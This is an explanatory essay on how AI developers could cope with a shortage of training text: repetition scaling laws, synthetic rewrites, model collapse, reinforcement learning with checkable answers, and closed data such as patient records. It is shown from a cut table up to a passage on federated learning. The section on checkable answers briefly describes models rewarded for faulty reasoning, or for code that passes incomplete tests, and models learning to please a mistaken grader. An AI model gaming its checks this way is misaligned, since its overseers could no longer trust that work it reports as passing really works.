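| No limit | 16 times |

If this formula holds for the roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens of usable public text, training on them four times would be as useful as training once on about 370 trillion distinct tokens.

The formula wrongly assumes that extra passes never do harm. After enough passes, a model starts to memorise its training text, including accidental details, and gets worse at predicting new text. This overfitting occurred in some of the 2023 runs, and for those the formula predicted too low a loss.

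Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, corrected this by counting repeated tokens at full value and then adding a penalty for overfitting. The simplest version of their law is

L = E + A/N^a + B/(U × (1 + R))^b + P × R × N/U

The last term is a new penalty, and P is a constant they fitted to their training runs. The penalty grows with the number of repeats (R) and with the number of parameters per distinct token (N/U), because a large model can memorise a small dataset more easily. In a more detailed version, each repeat does more damage than the one before. Even the simpler version fits better than the 2023 formula, including on the 2023 team's published data.

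The laws also imply different choices of model. Lovelace and colleagues trained the model that each law predicted would be best for 500 million distinct tokens and a budget of 2 × 10^19 operations. The table gives each model's perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Law | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
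| Muennighoff and colleagues, 2023 | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, 2026 | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

Developers who are short of text may therefore do better to spend extra compute on a larger model than on more passes over the same text, which is the opposite of what the 2023 team recommended.

Developers can also reduce overfitting directly through regularisation, any change to training that makes memorising harder. The most common form is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if the data keeps pushing it up. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay to ten times its usual strength cut P by about 70%. Under their simple law, a developer could then repeat the data about 3.3 times as often for the same penalty.

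*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) added another form of regularisation. The models trained on each passage twice, once as written and once with random tokens hidden, so they were less able to rely on memorising the exact wording. When combined with strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text. The method takes more compute per step, and the team tested it only on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

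Xu and colleagues also found a problem with the basic scaling law. Its data term doesn't depend on model size, so training on 100 million distinct tokens instead of 400 million should raise the loss of a small model and a large one by the same amount. In their experiments, it raised the large model's loss more. A shortage of text may therefore hurt large models more than the basic law implies, at least when they train for many passes.

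The value of repetition also varies with the type of training. In *When Data Is Scarce*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) estimated R* at only 4.4 for ordinary models, so even unlimited repetition could be worth no more than 5.4 times the dataset. R* rose to 6.9 for sparse models, in which half the parameters are zero at any time and the zeroed half keeps changing during training. Both values are well below the 15 that Muennighoff's team found, so sixteen passes is not a safe general rule.

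### Learning more from each token

The largest measured gains from ordinary text come from methods that use enormous amounts of compute. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained on only 200 million tokens of web text but set no limit on passes or parameters. With standard settings, their best loss was 3.75, and beyond a certain size, larger models did worse. When they raised weight decay, to about 30 times the usual level for the largest models, larger models kept improving, and the fitted curve levelled off at 3.43.

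An ensemble, which averages the predictions of several models trained separately on the same text, did better still. Each model started from different random parameters and processed the text in a different order, so the models may have learned different patterns. The fitted curve approaches a loss of 3.17 as the number and size of the models increase without limit. Standard training would need 5.17 times as much data to reach that loss.

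The 5.17 is an extrapolation to infinitely many infinitely large models. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, and its gain was 3.75. Under the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 200 million tokens would suit a 10-million-parameter model trained for a single pass. The ensemble had 7 billion parameters in total, and its members made about 16 passes, so it took roughly 10,000 times as much compute as that small model would.

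A developer with 100 trillion tokens couldn't afford to multiply its compute by anything like that. Also, the largest dataset the team tested had only 1.6 billion tokens. Their fitted curves suggest that the gain would be about the same for larger datasets, but one of 15 trillion tokens is over 9,000 times as large as any they tested.

Even if a fivefold gain did carry over, it would postpone a shortage by less than two years if training sets grew 2.4-fold a year, as they did until 2025. At the slower rate that open developers have reported since, about a quarter a year, it would postpone a shortage by about seven years.

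These methods may be useful sooner for small specialist datasets, because training on them many times takes relatively little compute. Kim and colleagues further trained an existing model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. The comparison favors the ensemble, because the single model used settings from an earlier paper. About half of the improvement on the 4 billion tokens came from better settings and repetition, before the team combined any models.

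Diffusion language models approach the same problem differently. In the most successful kind, the training software hides random tokens throughout a passage, and the model fills them in from the context on both sides instead of always predicting the next token. To write new text, the model starts with every token hidden and reveals a few at a time. The hidden tokens change on each pass through the training data, so the same page gives the model a new exercise every time.

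Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* that diffusion models need two to five times as much data as ordinary language models when each text is used only once. But they can be trained on the same text far more times before they get worse. From more than 21,000 small training runs, the team predicted that a diffusion model with 10 billion parameters could make about 1,100 passes over a trillion tokens before reaching that point.

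Some of this advantage came from comparing diffusion models with poorly tuned ordinary ones. When Xu and colleagues trained models on 100 million distinct tokens with the usual weight decay, a diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and an ordinary one reached 3.88. With strong weight decay, the ordinary model improved to 3.42 and the diffusion model to 3.48. The two are roughly level, because the diffusion model's figure is an upper estimate and its true loss may be lower. Hiding tokens seems to help mainly by preventing overfitting, and developers can prevent much of the overfitting in an ordinary model with better settings.

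Current models also fail to learn some of the usable information in their training data. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier* (Fang et al., 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B scored 10 percentage points higher on the MMLU exam questions when it could look up passages from existing pretraining datasets and use extra compute to read them before answering. A model that had fully absorbed such text would have gained less from looking it up.

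### Rewriting human text

Developers can also have a language model rewrite each human document, for example as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. Unlike repeating the original, training on rewrites presents the same content in different words, which makes it harder for the model being trained to rely on memorised phrases.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had a model write up to 32 versions of each web page. Adding these to the original pages gave a data-efficiency gain of 1.48, and further versions hardly helped. They got a gain of 1.80 by splitting each page into pieces and inserting a generated explanation of how each piece leads to the next.

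*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) trained the rewriter itself, rewarding it for writing well, staying faithful to the source and covering what the new model had not yet learned. Training on repeated text is equivalent to training on some amount of distinct text. The new models did as well as if they had seen 3.4 to 5.2 times that amount.

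In both studies, however, the model that rewrote the text had already been trained on far more data than the new model received. Kim and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite a dataset of 200 million tokens, whereas Meta trained the Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion. Some of the gain could therefore come from knowledge that the rewriter added from its earlier training. Kim and colleagues argue that this isn't the whole explanation, but they didn't train a rewriter from scratch to check.

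Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, did run that check, and they also counted the cost of rewriting. They based their work on a scaling law with two changes:

L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E(q) + F(q, D, T)

Here q is the share of training tokens that are rewrites, and T is the number of distinct human tokens available. E, the loss that no amount of data removes, is a constant in the basic law, but here it depends on q. More rewrites make the training text less like the human text used to test the model, which raises E. But rewrites can also cover some material better than the original pages do, which lowers E, so the best mixture balances the two effects.

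F is the penalty for repetition. The model trains on (1 − q) × D human tokens, so it makes (1 − q) × D/T passes over the human text. F is zero up to one pass and grows with more passes. A larger share of rewrites lowers F because rewrites replace repeated human text.

The total compute includes a charge for rewriting:

C = 6 × N × D + 4 × M × q × D

The first term is the usual training compute. In the second, M is the number of parameters in the rewriter, which performs about 2 operations per parameter for each token it reads from the original or writes in the new version.

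Rewriting is a poor use of compute for small models. If rewrites from a 1.7-billion-parameter model made up 32% of the training data, a developer training a 100-million-parameter model would use 78% of its compute on rewriting, compared with under 2% for a 22-billion-parameter model. On general web text, the estimated best share of rewrites therefore rises with the compute budget, from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 operations to 32% at 10^22.

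Roberts and colleagues tested the forecast by training four models with the larger budget, on data that was 0%, 32%, 50% or 100% rewrites. The model with 32% did best, and its loss was within 1.1% of the prediction. They also cite an earlier study of more than a thousand smaller models in which the best mixtures contained about 30% rephrased text, although that study did not count the resources used for rewriting.

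For mathematics and computer code, the best share of rewritten text was 100%. Roberts and colleagues attribute this to the rewriter, a small open model called SmolLM2, which had trained on better mathematics and code than their web pages contained. For those subjects, the rewrites passed on the rewriter's knowledge.

The model trained on 32% rewrites also predicted text better than its rewriter on 10 of 16 sources, with about a tenth of the training compute. This is less impressive given that the model had 22 billion parameters and the rewriter only 1.7 billion. A 22-billion-parameter model trained only on human text beat the rewriter on six sources. The rewriter was still slightly better on average across all 16, mostly because it was much better at code. Neither this comparison nor the compute counted in the law includes the compute used to train the rewriter.

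Still, the result shows that a rewriter's ability doesn't limit the ability of models trained on its text. Adding rewrites lowered the loss on 14 of the 16 sources compared with human text alone.

The separate test on a fixed supply of text is more relevant to a real shortage. The team pretrained a rewriter, no larger than the model it was meant to help, on 5 billion tokens of web text. Its only other training text was 1,000 documents, about 7 million tokens, that a stronger model had rewritten to demonstrate the task. The rewriter therefore had little outside knowledge to pass on.

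Models trained on both the human text and the rewrites beat the best models trained on repeated human text alone, at all four sizes from 550 million to 3 billion parameters. With repetition alone, the loss started to rise once the budget exceeded three passes over the human text. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best share of rewrites grew from 13% at the smallest budget to 71% at the largest. Models trained on repetition alone answered questions better when compute was limited, but models that also trained on rewrites did better once the budget exceeded about six passes.

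How much rewriting helps depends on the original text. Rewrites helped less when Roberts and colleagues started from a different web dataset. They tried only four styles of rewriting, and the largest model in the fixed-supply test was far smaller than the models developers sell.

### When synthetic text makes models worse

A well-known experiment seems to contradict these results. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles and had it write a new dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that text and repeated the process for several generations. Perplexity was 34 with the real articles and got worse by 20 to 28 points. By the fifth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a passage about translation into more than 100 languages.

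Training each model on the previous model's output can lead to model collapse, in which rare material disappears first and the output eventually shrinks to a narrow range. The main cause is that every dataset is a finite sample. Suppose one document in a million mentions a certain rare bird, and a model has learned that frequency perfectly. If it writes a million documents, there is a 37% chance that none mentions the bird. A model trained on those documents then can't learn that the bird exists, and neither can any later one. Errors from imperfect models and imperfect training add to the loss.

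In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that developers don't throw away old data when they add new data. The researchers trained a series of small models on children's stories. When each model's output replaced the previous dataset, the loss rose with every generation. When they kept the original stories and added each model's output to them, the loss stayed level or fell.

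The simple mathematical model in their paper explains the difference. If each new dataset replaces the old one, every generation adds the same amount of error, so ten generations add ten times as much as one. If the data accumulates, the output of generation i makes up only about 1/i of the total, and the error it adds shrinks as 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... never exceeds 1.65, so the total error stays below 1.65 times the first generation's error, however many generations follow.

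Enlarging the dataset is not enough to stop models from getting worse if the original data is discarded. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues let the dataset grow at the same rate but filled it only with synthetic text, the models still got worse, though more slowly. Their evidence is limited, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories and the largest language model had only 125 million parameters. In a test with pictures of faces, keeping the original images and adding synthetic ones slowed the decline but did not stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared.

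The results fit together once the training conditions are clear:

| What each new model trains on | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | Steady decline | Shumailov and colleagues; Gerstgrasser and colleagues |
| The previous model's output and 10% of the original data | Slight decline | Shumailov and colleagues |
| The original data and all output so far | No decline for text, slow decline for faces | Gerstgrasser and colleagues |
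| Human documents and rewrites of them | Better than human documents alone | Roberts and colleagues |

In *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026), a small language model collapsed when it trained only on synthetic documents, but improved over successive generations when the researchers added new human-written ones.

Some theorists are even more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also warns that a small proportion is enough to cause collapse. Part of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser's team says a model collapses if its error keeps growing from one generation to the next, whereas the proof concerns a model whose error stops shrinking as its dataset grows. A developer could reach that limit even if no new model does worse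 than the last.

Such a limit need not be bad. In Roberts's law, a good mixture of rewrites and human text lowers E, the loss that more data can't remove, although careless synthetic text raises it.

Developers of large English-language models can avoid the worst conditions because they have kept their old web archives and can choose which synthetic text to add. Languages with little text are at more risk. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that machine-written text can easily swamp a small body of real writing, and that filters meant to remove it may delete genuine but unusual language. This argument is about what could happen, but it follows from the mechanism of collapse, in which a general model first loses rare material such as the dialect of a small community.

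### Practising on problems with checkable answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model generates its own training data by attempting tasks, and an automatic check decides which attempts it should learn from. On a mathematics problem, one round of training works like this:

1. The developer picks a problem with a known answer, such as how many positive whole numbers divide 360 exactly. The answer is 24.
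2. The model writes eight solutions. It chooses each token partly at random, so the solutions differ.
3. A program compares each final answer with 24. Suppose two solutions are right. They get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0.
4. The program subtracts the average reward, 0.25, from each result. The right solutions now score +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.
5. The training software adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in the right solutions become more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely.
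6. The updated model moves on to another problem.

The developer needs only a problem and a way to check the answer, not a written solution for the model to copy. The model can therefore produce many pages of worked reasoning from one short line of human data.

The data can also be better than the model that produced it. In this example, the model was right only a quarter of the time, but it was trained only on solutions with the right answer. A model that imitates human text learns people's mistakes along with their knowledge, whereas checking the answers removes many mistakes from the generated data. The next round starts from a better model, which can solve harder problems and produce even better data.

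In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1-Zero, a pretrained model that it had trained further in this way without first showing it human-written solutions. This training raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, from 15.6% to 71.0%. Such training had already surpassed human ability in games. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go only by playing against itself, with the rules determining the winner, and then won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

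The method has trouble getting started on problems that are far too hard, because if all eight solutions are wrong, they all score zero after the subtraction and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem a quarter of the time has a 90% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. If it solves the problem one time in a hundred, the chance is about 8%, and at one time in ten thousand, it is less than 0.1%. The model also learns nothing from problems it always solves. Developers therefore need a steady supply of problems that are hard but solvable for the current model, and good pretraining on human text makes the early successes possible.

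Training on automatically checked answers works best where the checks are fast, inexpensive and hard to cheat. A program can compare a number with the known answer, run software against a set of tests, or verify a formal proof. But a model can still be rewarded for reaching the right number through faulty reasoning, or for writing software that passes an incomplete set of tests but doesn't work. Formal proofs are safer because the program checks every step of the argument.

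No such check exists for whether an essay is wise, and it may take years to find out whether a business plan or a medical treatment works. Developers can ask people or other models to grade such work, but the model then learns to produce what the grader rewards, even where the grader is wrong. Gains on checkable tasks therefore don't show how much models will improve at open-ended work.

### Does synthetic data only compress its source?

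Trask and Strahm dismiss synthetic data as "merely a compressed form of the data it is derived from". If that is right, developers have no real alternative to opening up closed data, as Trask and Strahm propose.

Their claim has a sound basis in information theory. Suppose a model learns about the world only from a set of documents and then writes new ones. The new documents can't contain more information about the world than the old ones, a result called the data processing inequality. A model trained on every public article about a disease could rewrite them a thousand times without revealing the result of an unpublished drug trial.

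But synthetic text can be worth adding even when it contains no new information, because the inequality limits how much information a text contains, not how much a model learns from it. In 2025 experiments, Kim and colleagues had a model write synthetic text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model clearly beat the one that had written the text, although it had no other source of information. The fixed-supply test by Roberts and colleagues, which used almost no outside help, suggests the same.

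Rewrites from a stronger outside model don't fit the claim well either. Such a model adds knowledge from its own training data, so its rewrites may contain facts that the original page lacked. The claim then holds only if the "source" includes everything the rewriter learned from. These rewrites still help a developer who doesn't have the rewriter's training data, but they can't add to the total stock of human knowledge that models learn from.

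The claim fails for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because the check adds information that the model's own text did not contain, such as which of the eight solutions were right. Trask and Strahm nearly concede this when they count the data that DeepMind generated from Atari and Go among the major advances in AI. AlphaGo Zero never saw human games, so the games it generated were not a compressed form of them.

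The best moves in Go follow from the rules, so in a sense the information was there all along. In the same sense, a page of axioms contains all of mathematics, but people still have to work out the proofs. Compute can supply knowledge that follows from known rules or axioms, but not the result of the unpublished trial, which somebody has to measure or disclose.

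## How much private data could train a model, and would it help?

For text, the likely multiple is far smaller than the "million times more data for AI" in the title of Trask and Strahm's essay. The amount of data is also a poor guide to its value, since some of the most useful datasets in AI have been small.

### Where the million comes from

Trask and Strahm compare the world's 180 zettabytes of data with the largest training set they could find, the one for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth. They calculate that this set is about 180 terabytes, allowing 6 terabytes of text for each trillion of its 30 trillion tokens. The world's data is about a billion times larger.

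They also give a ratio of a billion between the world's data and the data used to train GPT-4 and several other models. Their ratio of a million compares the world's data with the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of old web pages, books and recordings. Their summary applies "over a million times" to training sets, which understates their own figure by a factor of a thousand.

Neither ratio shows how much more data a model could learn from. The 180 zettabytes, apparently IDC's total for a single year, includes copies and data that nobody keeps, while a training set consists of filtered text. The table roughly corrects for this, using IDC's estimates that people keep about 2% of a year's data and that about one byte in ten is original.

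| What is counted | Amount | Multiple of the largest training set |
|---|---|---|
| All data created, copied or consumed in a year | 180 zettabytes | 1 billion |
| The part that people keep | 3.6 zettabytes | 20 million |
| The part of that which is original | 0.36 zettabytes | 2 million |
| The same data valued as video, in text tokens | 19 quadrillion tokens | 650 |

The last row uses Villalobos and colleagues' assumption that a second of video is worth 30 text tokens. At that rate, an hour of high-definition video, which may take up 2 gigabytes, is worth only 108,000 tokens, or about 430 kilobytes of text.

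The result could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Some of the data is text, which is far more useful per byte than video, and data from earlier years also exists. IDC's ratio of originals to copies covers all data and may differ for stored data. But any reasonable correction would still leave a figure well below a billion.

Trask and Strahm also give a reason to doubt that developers could use so much data. They argue that companies with undisclosed training sets can't secretly be using 10 to 100 times more data, because that would take 10 to 100 times as much computing power. By the same reasoning, a million times more data would take a million times as much computing power, even if the model stayed the same size.

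### Counting private text

Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much text people have written in places that search engines can't reach. They estimated the total for social media by dividing the estimated amount of text on each of four platforms by that platform's share of web traffic. Facebook's 3 billion users write an average of one post and five comments a month, which the researchers estimated at about 100 trillion tokens over ten years. Facebook has 3.6% of web traffic, so all such platforms would hold about 3,000 trillion tokens.

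The same calculation gives only 140 trillion tokens when it starts from Reddit. The geometric mean of the four platforms' estimates, an average that limits the effect of extreme values, is 760 trillion, or roughly a quadrillion.

Messaging apps hold about another quadrillion tokens. Meta's apps carried 100 billion messages a day in 2020, or 165 trillion tokens a year at 4.5 tokens per message. The 4.5 figure looks too low, because the average message in the sample had 5.66 words, which is about 7 tokens at the study's own ratio of 0.8 words per token. The messaging total should therefore be more than 50% higher. The study also leaves e-mail out of its total, although it estimates that one year of original e-mail contains about 625 trillion tokens.

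Adding a quadrillion tokens for the public web, toward the high end of the study's estimate, gives a total of about 3 quadrillion, or 100 times a training set of 30 trillion tokens. If only a fifth of that total were good enough to use, as in the middle estimate for web pages, 600 trillion tokens would remain, or 20 times the training set.

Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this private text would delay when developers run out by about a year and a half. The delay is short because the public web already supplies much of the total and because they forecast that training sets will grow 2.4-fold a year. If training sets instead grew by about 25% a year, as open developers' sets have recently, the delay would be nearly six years.

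The researchers expect the real gain to be smaller. Training on private messages would gravely violate the privacy of the people who wrote them, and social media posts are probably worse training material than web pages. Competing companies also control the platforms, so no single developer is likely to get all the text.

### Why the two answers differ

Trask and Strahm count bytes of every kind, so their larger figure includes a vast amount of material of little use for training a model. Villalobos and colleagues count only text, and mostly text that people write to each other. Their estimate leaves out hospital records, factory measurements and companies' internal documents, which Trask and Strahm consider especially valuable. Neither estimate measures how much useful closed data exists.

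The two teams also express their results differently, one as a multiple and the other as a delay. A multiple sounds larger than the equivalent delay because training sets have grown exponentially. Even a true millionfold increase in usable data would last only about 16 years if training sets kept growing 2.4-fold a year.

Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that astronomy and genomics produce several million terabytes of data a year. They convert this into a stock of about 10^18 tokens, a thousand times their estimates for text, images and video, but they don't count on it because the data is noisy and highly repetitive. Any two people's genomes, for example, are about 99.9% identical, though the differences may matter a great deal to someone studying a rare disease.

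Trask and Strahm argue that private data is unusually good because organisations rely on it and therefore keep checking it. This is plausible for bank balances, which customers will dispute if they are wrong, but less so for doctors' notes, which can contradict themselves, or for archives that nobody opens.

### What patient records have added

Health care offers some of the best evidence of what a model can learn from closed data. Epic, whose software many American hospitals use for patient records, runs a pooled database called Cosmos. It holds records, without names, of more than 300 million patients from 310 health systems. Only health systems that contribute data can use it.

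Waxler, Blazek and colleagues trained three models, called Comet, on the records of 118 million of these patients (*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, 2025). Most of the team worked for Epic. The models process medical events instead of prose. Each diagnosis, prescription, laboratory result or gap in time becomes one or more tokens, and the model learns to predict the next token. To estimate a patient's risk of stroke, it generates many possible continuations of their record and counts how many include a stroke.

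The 118 million records came to only 151 billion tokens, about 1% of the size of a common dataset for pretraining language models. Waxler and colleagues compared the models on 78 tasks with simpler models they had trained separately for each task. They mostly measured performance by AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had the event than to a random patient who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

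The largest Comet model scored 0.770 at predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, compared with 0.717 for the best task-specific model. It matched or beat the other models on most tasks. But it did worse on every diagnosis tested in patients treated for high cholesterol, and the team could not explain why.

Performance improved on nearly every task as the models grew from 62 million to a billion parameters. This is good evidence that larger models trained with more computing learn more from patient records. It does not show how much another 100 million patients would add, because all three models trained on the same dataset, and the largest made more than ten passes over it.

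*Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes Epic's newer model, which has 4.3 billion parameters. The table compares this model with the earlier billion-parameter one.

| Task | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Return to hospital within 30 days (AUC) | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Average error in predicted length of stay | 2.85 days | 2.77 days |
| Error in predicted laboratory values | Baseline | 18% to 46% lower |
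| New diagnoses of six diseases (AUC) | Baseline | From 1.7% lower to 1.9% higher |

Size does not explain all of this, because Nagarathnam and colleagues also added 49 million children to the data, along with blood pressure and other measurements, prescription details, and recorded deaths. They sorted laboratory results into 30 ranges instead of 10, so the model could distinguish a slightly high value from a dangerous one. The finer ranges alone may account for much of the improvement in predicting laboratory values. The newer model processed 56% fewer tokens in training than its predecessor but used 2.2 times as much computing.

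A much smaller dataset can also support useful predictions. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a model trained on data from 402,799 volunteers in UK Biobank, a long-running health study. The model predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases from a person's past diagnoses, sex, weight, smoking and drinking. The best models for this amount of data had only about 2 million parameters. Models trained on more participants made better predictions.

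Delphi-2M's average AUC was about 0.76 for a person's next diagnosis and 0.70 for predictions ten years ahead. These scores compare people of the same age and sex, so they aren't raised by the fact that older people are ill more often. But the model predicted diabetes less accurately than a single blood test.

Shmatko and colleagues then tested the model, without retraining it, on 1.93 million people in Danish health registries. Its AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar test on later British records. Most of what it had learned therefore applied in another country. The Danish records were used only for testing, so the result doesn't show how much training on both countries' records would improve the model.

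The model also learned some quirks of how UK Biobank collected its data. It predicted a sepsis rate eight times as high for people with any other hospital record as for people with none, partly because some participants' hospital records were missing from the database. More data of the same kind would not remove this bias.

### Could public text have taught the same things?

In *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders*, Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2025) compared a language model trained on general text with a specialised model trained on 2.57 million Stanford patient records. For the language model, they rewrote each patient's medical codes as a plain list of terms. Each model turned a patient's history into a set of numbers, and a simple classifier used those numbers to make predictions on 15 tasks.

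| Basis for the predictions | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Model trained on Stanford records | 0.769 |
| Language model trained on general text | 0.769 |
| Both models combined | 0.788 |
| Counts of medical codes, with no pretrained model | 0.777 |

Pretraining on public text worked as well for these tasks as pretraining on millions of private records. The result from combining the two models suggests that they had learned partly different things, but the margins of error, about 0.02 either way, overlap. Simply counting codes worked about as well, so neither kind of pretraining helped much when the classifier had plenty of examples.

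Those examples were closed data. Every method in the table needed records of Stanford patients with known outcomes to train its classifier, so public text replaced private data only in the first stage of training. The Stanford dataset is also much smaller than Cosmos, and a model trained on 118 million patients might have stayed ahead.

The specialised model also recognised only 16% of the medical codes when Hegselmann and colleagues moved it to UK Biobank, because British records use different ones. The language model could read the description of any code, and it did significantly better on 6 of 25 tasks and no worse on the others. But it took nearly 22 hours to process the Stanford test data, compared with six minutes for the specialised model.

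Developers can also combine the two approaches by training a language model further on medical data. *EHR-R1* (2025) describes a 72-billion-parameter language model specialised for health records. The model beat a general model of the same size in all three categories of Stanford tasks tested, though it had not trained on those tasks.

### BloombergGPT

Bloomberg, the financial data company, made an early attempt to train a language model on its archives. Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023), in *BloombergGPT*, combined 363 billion tokens of financial text with 345 billion tokens from public datasets. The resulting model had 50 billion parameters.

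Little of BloombergGPT's training text was private, though people often treat the model as a test of private data. Of its financial tokens, 298 billion came from web pages and another 61 billion from company filings, press releases and other publishers' news. Only 5 billion tokens, or 0.7% of all the training data, came from Bloomberg's own news and analysis.

The model did well against the open models of its day. It averaged 62.5% on five public financial tests, while the best rival, with more than three times as many parameters, averaged 54.4%. On Bloomberg's internal tests of whether a text was good or bad news for a company or country, it averaged 62.5% and the best rival 35.8%. Its advantage in predicting text was largest for company filings, which are public but mostly PDF files. Wu and colleagues thought other developers had left such files out of their training data. Much of the gain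 may therefore have come from preparing neglected public documents.

The lead did not last. A few months later, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, compared Bloomberg's published scores with those of OpenAI's general models:

| Test | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about company earnings reports | 43.4% | 76.5% |
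| Whether a text is positive about a company | 75.1% | 88.1% |
| Classifying headlines about gold | 82.2% | 86.0% |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8% | 56.7% |

Li and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 did better because it was larger. OpenAI has not disclosed its training data, so outsiders can't tell how much financial text it contained or whether it included the public test questions. The comparison also left out Bloomberg's internal tests, where the company's archives might have helped most. Still, Bloomberg built a specialised model from mostly public text and lost most of its advantage within months to a model anyone could pay to use.

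### The Protein Data Bank and AlphaFold

The Protein Data Bank is the best example of a dataset that made a breakthrough possible. Scientists founded it in 1971 as a public archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, starting with seven entries. Measuring where one protein's atoms lie, most often by passing X-rays through a crystal of it, can take a laboratory months or years. By 2020 the archive held about 170,000 structures.

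A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and what it does in the body depends on how the chain folds. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 to predict the folded shape from the order of the amino acids. In a 2020 contest on structures the entrants had not seen, its typical error along the chain was about 1 ångström, roughly the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

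The archive's structure files take up roughly 200 gigabytes, about a thousandth of the training set that Trask and Strahm attribute to Llama 4 Behemoth. But repeating the measurements would cost $17 billion, based on a common estimate of about $100,000 per structure.

Scientists had also spent decades making the data usable. They submitted structures in a standard format, and the archive's staff checked them against known chemistry. Leading journals came to require the archive's reference number, which an editor could easily verify, before publishing a new structure. Medical journals that accept a promise to share data later have had much less success in getting data shared.

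Besides the measured structures, AlphaFold 2 needed databases of billions of amino-acid sequences, which show what parts of a protein tend to change together as species evolve. DeepMind also trained it on about 350,000 structures predicted by an earlier version of the model. Rival teams could use the same public archive of measured structures, and DeepMind had used it for the first AlphaFold, which was much less accurate in 2018. Most of the improvement from 2018 to 2020 came from a better model, though no team could have trained it without the measured structures.

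AlphaFold therefore supports the claim that good data can bring large advances, but it is weak evidence that opening private archives in their current state would help. The Protein Data Bank was always open, and its curators spent fifty years checking its entries and putting them in a common format. Few companies have done the same with their files.

### Which closed data could teach something new?

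Closed data is most likely to help when it records a measurement or outcome that nobody has published and that a model can't work out from public sources. Patient histories qualify, because medical textbooks describe diseases in general but not what happened to millions of individual patients. A drug company's failed experiments probably qualify too, since journals publish far more successes than failures. A factory's records of which parts broke and when might also qualify, although a model trained on them may be useful only for similar machines.

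The case for training on private messages is much weaker, despite their volume. Public forums already contain a lot of casual conversation, so another quadrillion tokens of it might teach a model little. Messages could add data for languages that people speak but rarely publish in. Villalobos and colleagues did not test this, and they note that the quality of messages as training data is poorly documented.

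Internal company documents are harder to judge. Many repeat what is in public manuals and reports, but some show how experienced people do a job step by step, which outsiders seldom see. Villalobos and colleagues suggest starting from the skills a model should have and then looking for the data needed to teach them. A developer who did this might prefer a few thousand well-documented projects to a company's entire archive.

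The gain for general models is also unproven. Comet and Delphi-2M make medical predictions, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of molecules. None of the studies behind these models added closed records to a general language model's pretraining data and measured whether it improved at other tasks. That experiment would be the most direct test of Trask and Strahm's prediction that closed data will produce the next great advance in AI as a whole.

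## Can closed data be used without handing it over?

Owners who share data usually lose control of the copy. Several techniques avoid this by training a model on data that never leaves the owner's computers. Hospitals and drug companies have tried them on real records, and the results give some evidence of how much closed data improves a model.

### One round of federated learning

In federated learning, the model goes to the data. Suppose three hospitals want a model that finds tumours in brain scans. Hospital A has 1,000 scans, B has 3,000 and C has 6,000. One round of training works like this:

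1. A central server sends each hospital the same model. One of its parameters has the value 2.00.
2. Each hospital briefly trains its copy on its own scans. The parameter rises by 0.30 at A, falls by 0.10 at B and rises by 0.20 at C.
3. The hospitals send these changes to the server and keep the scans.
4. The server averages the changes, weighted by the number of scans: 0.1 × 0.30 − 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12.
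5. The parameter becomes 2.12. The server updates every other parameter in the same way and sends out the new model for the next round.

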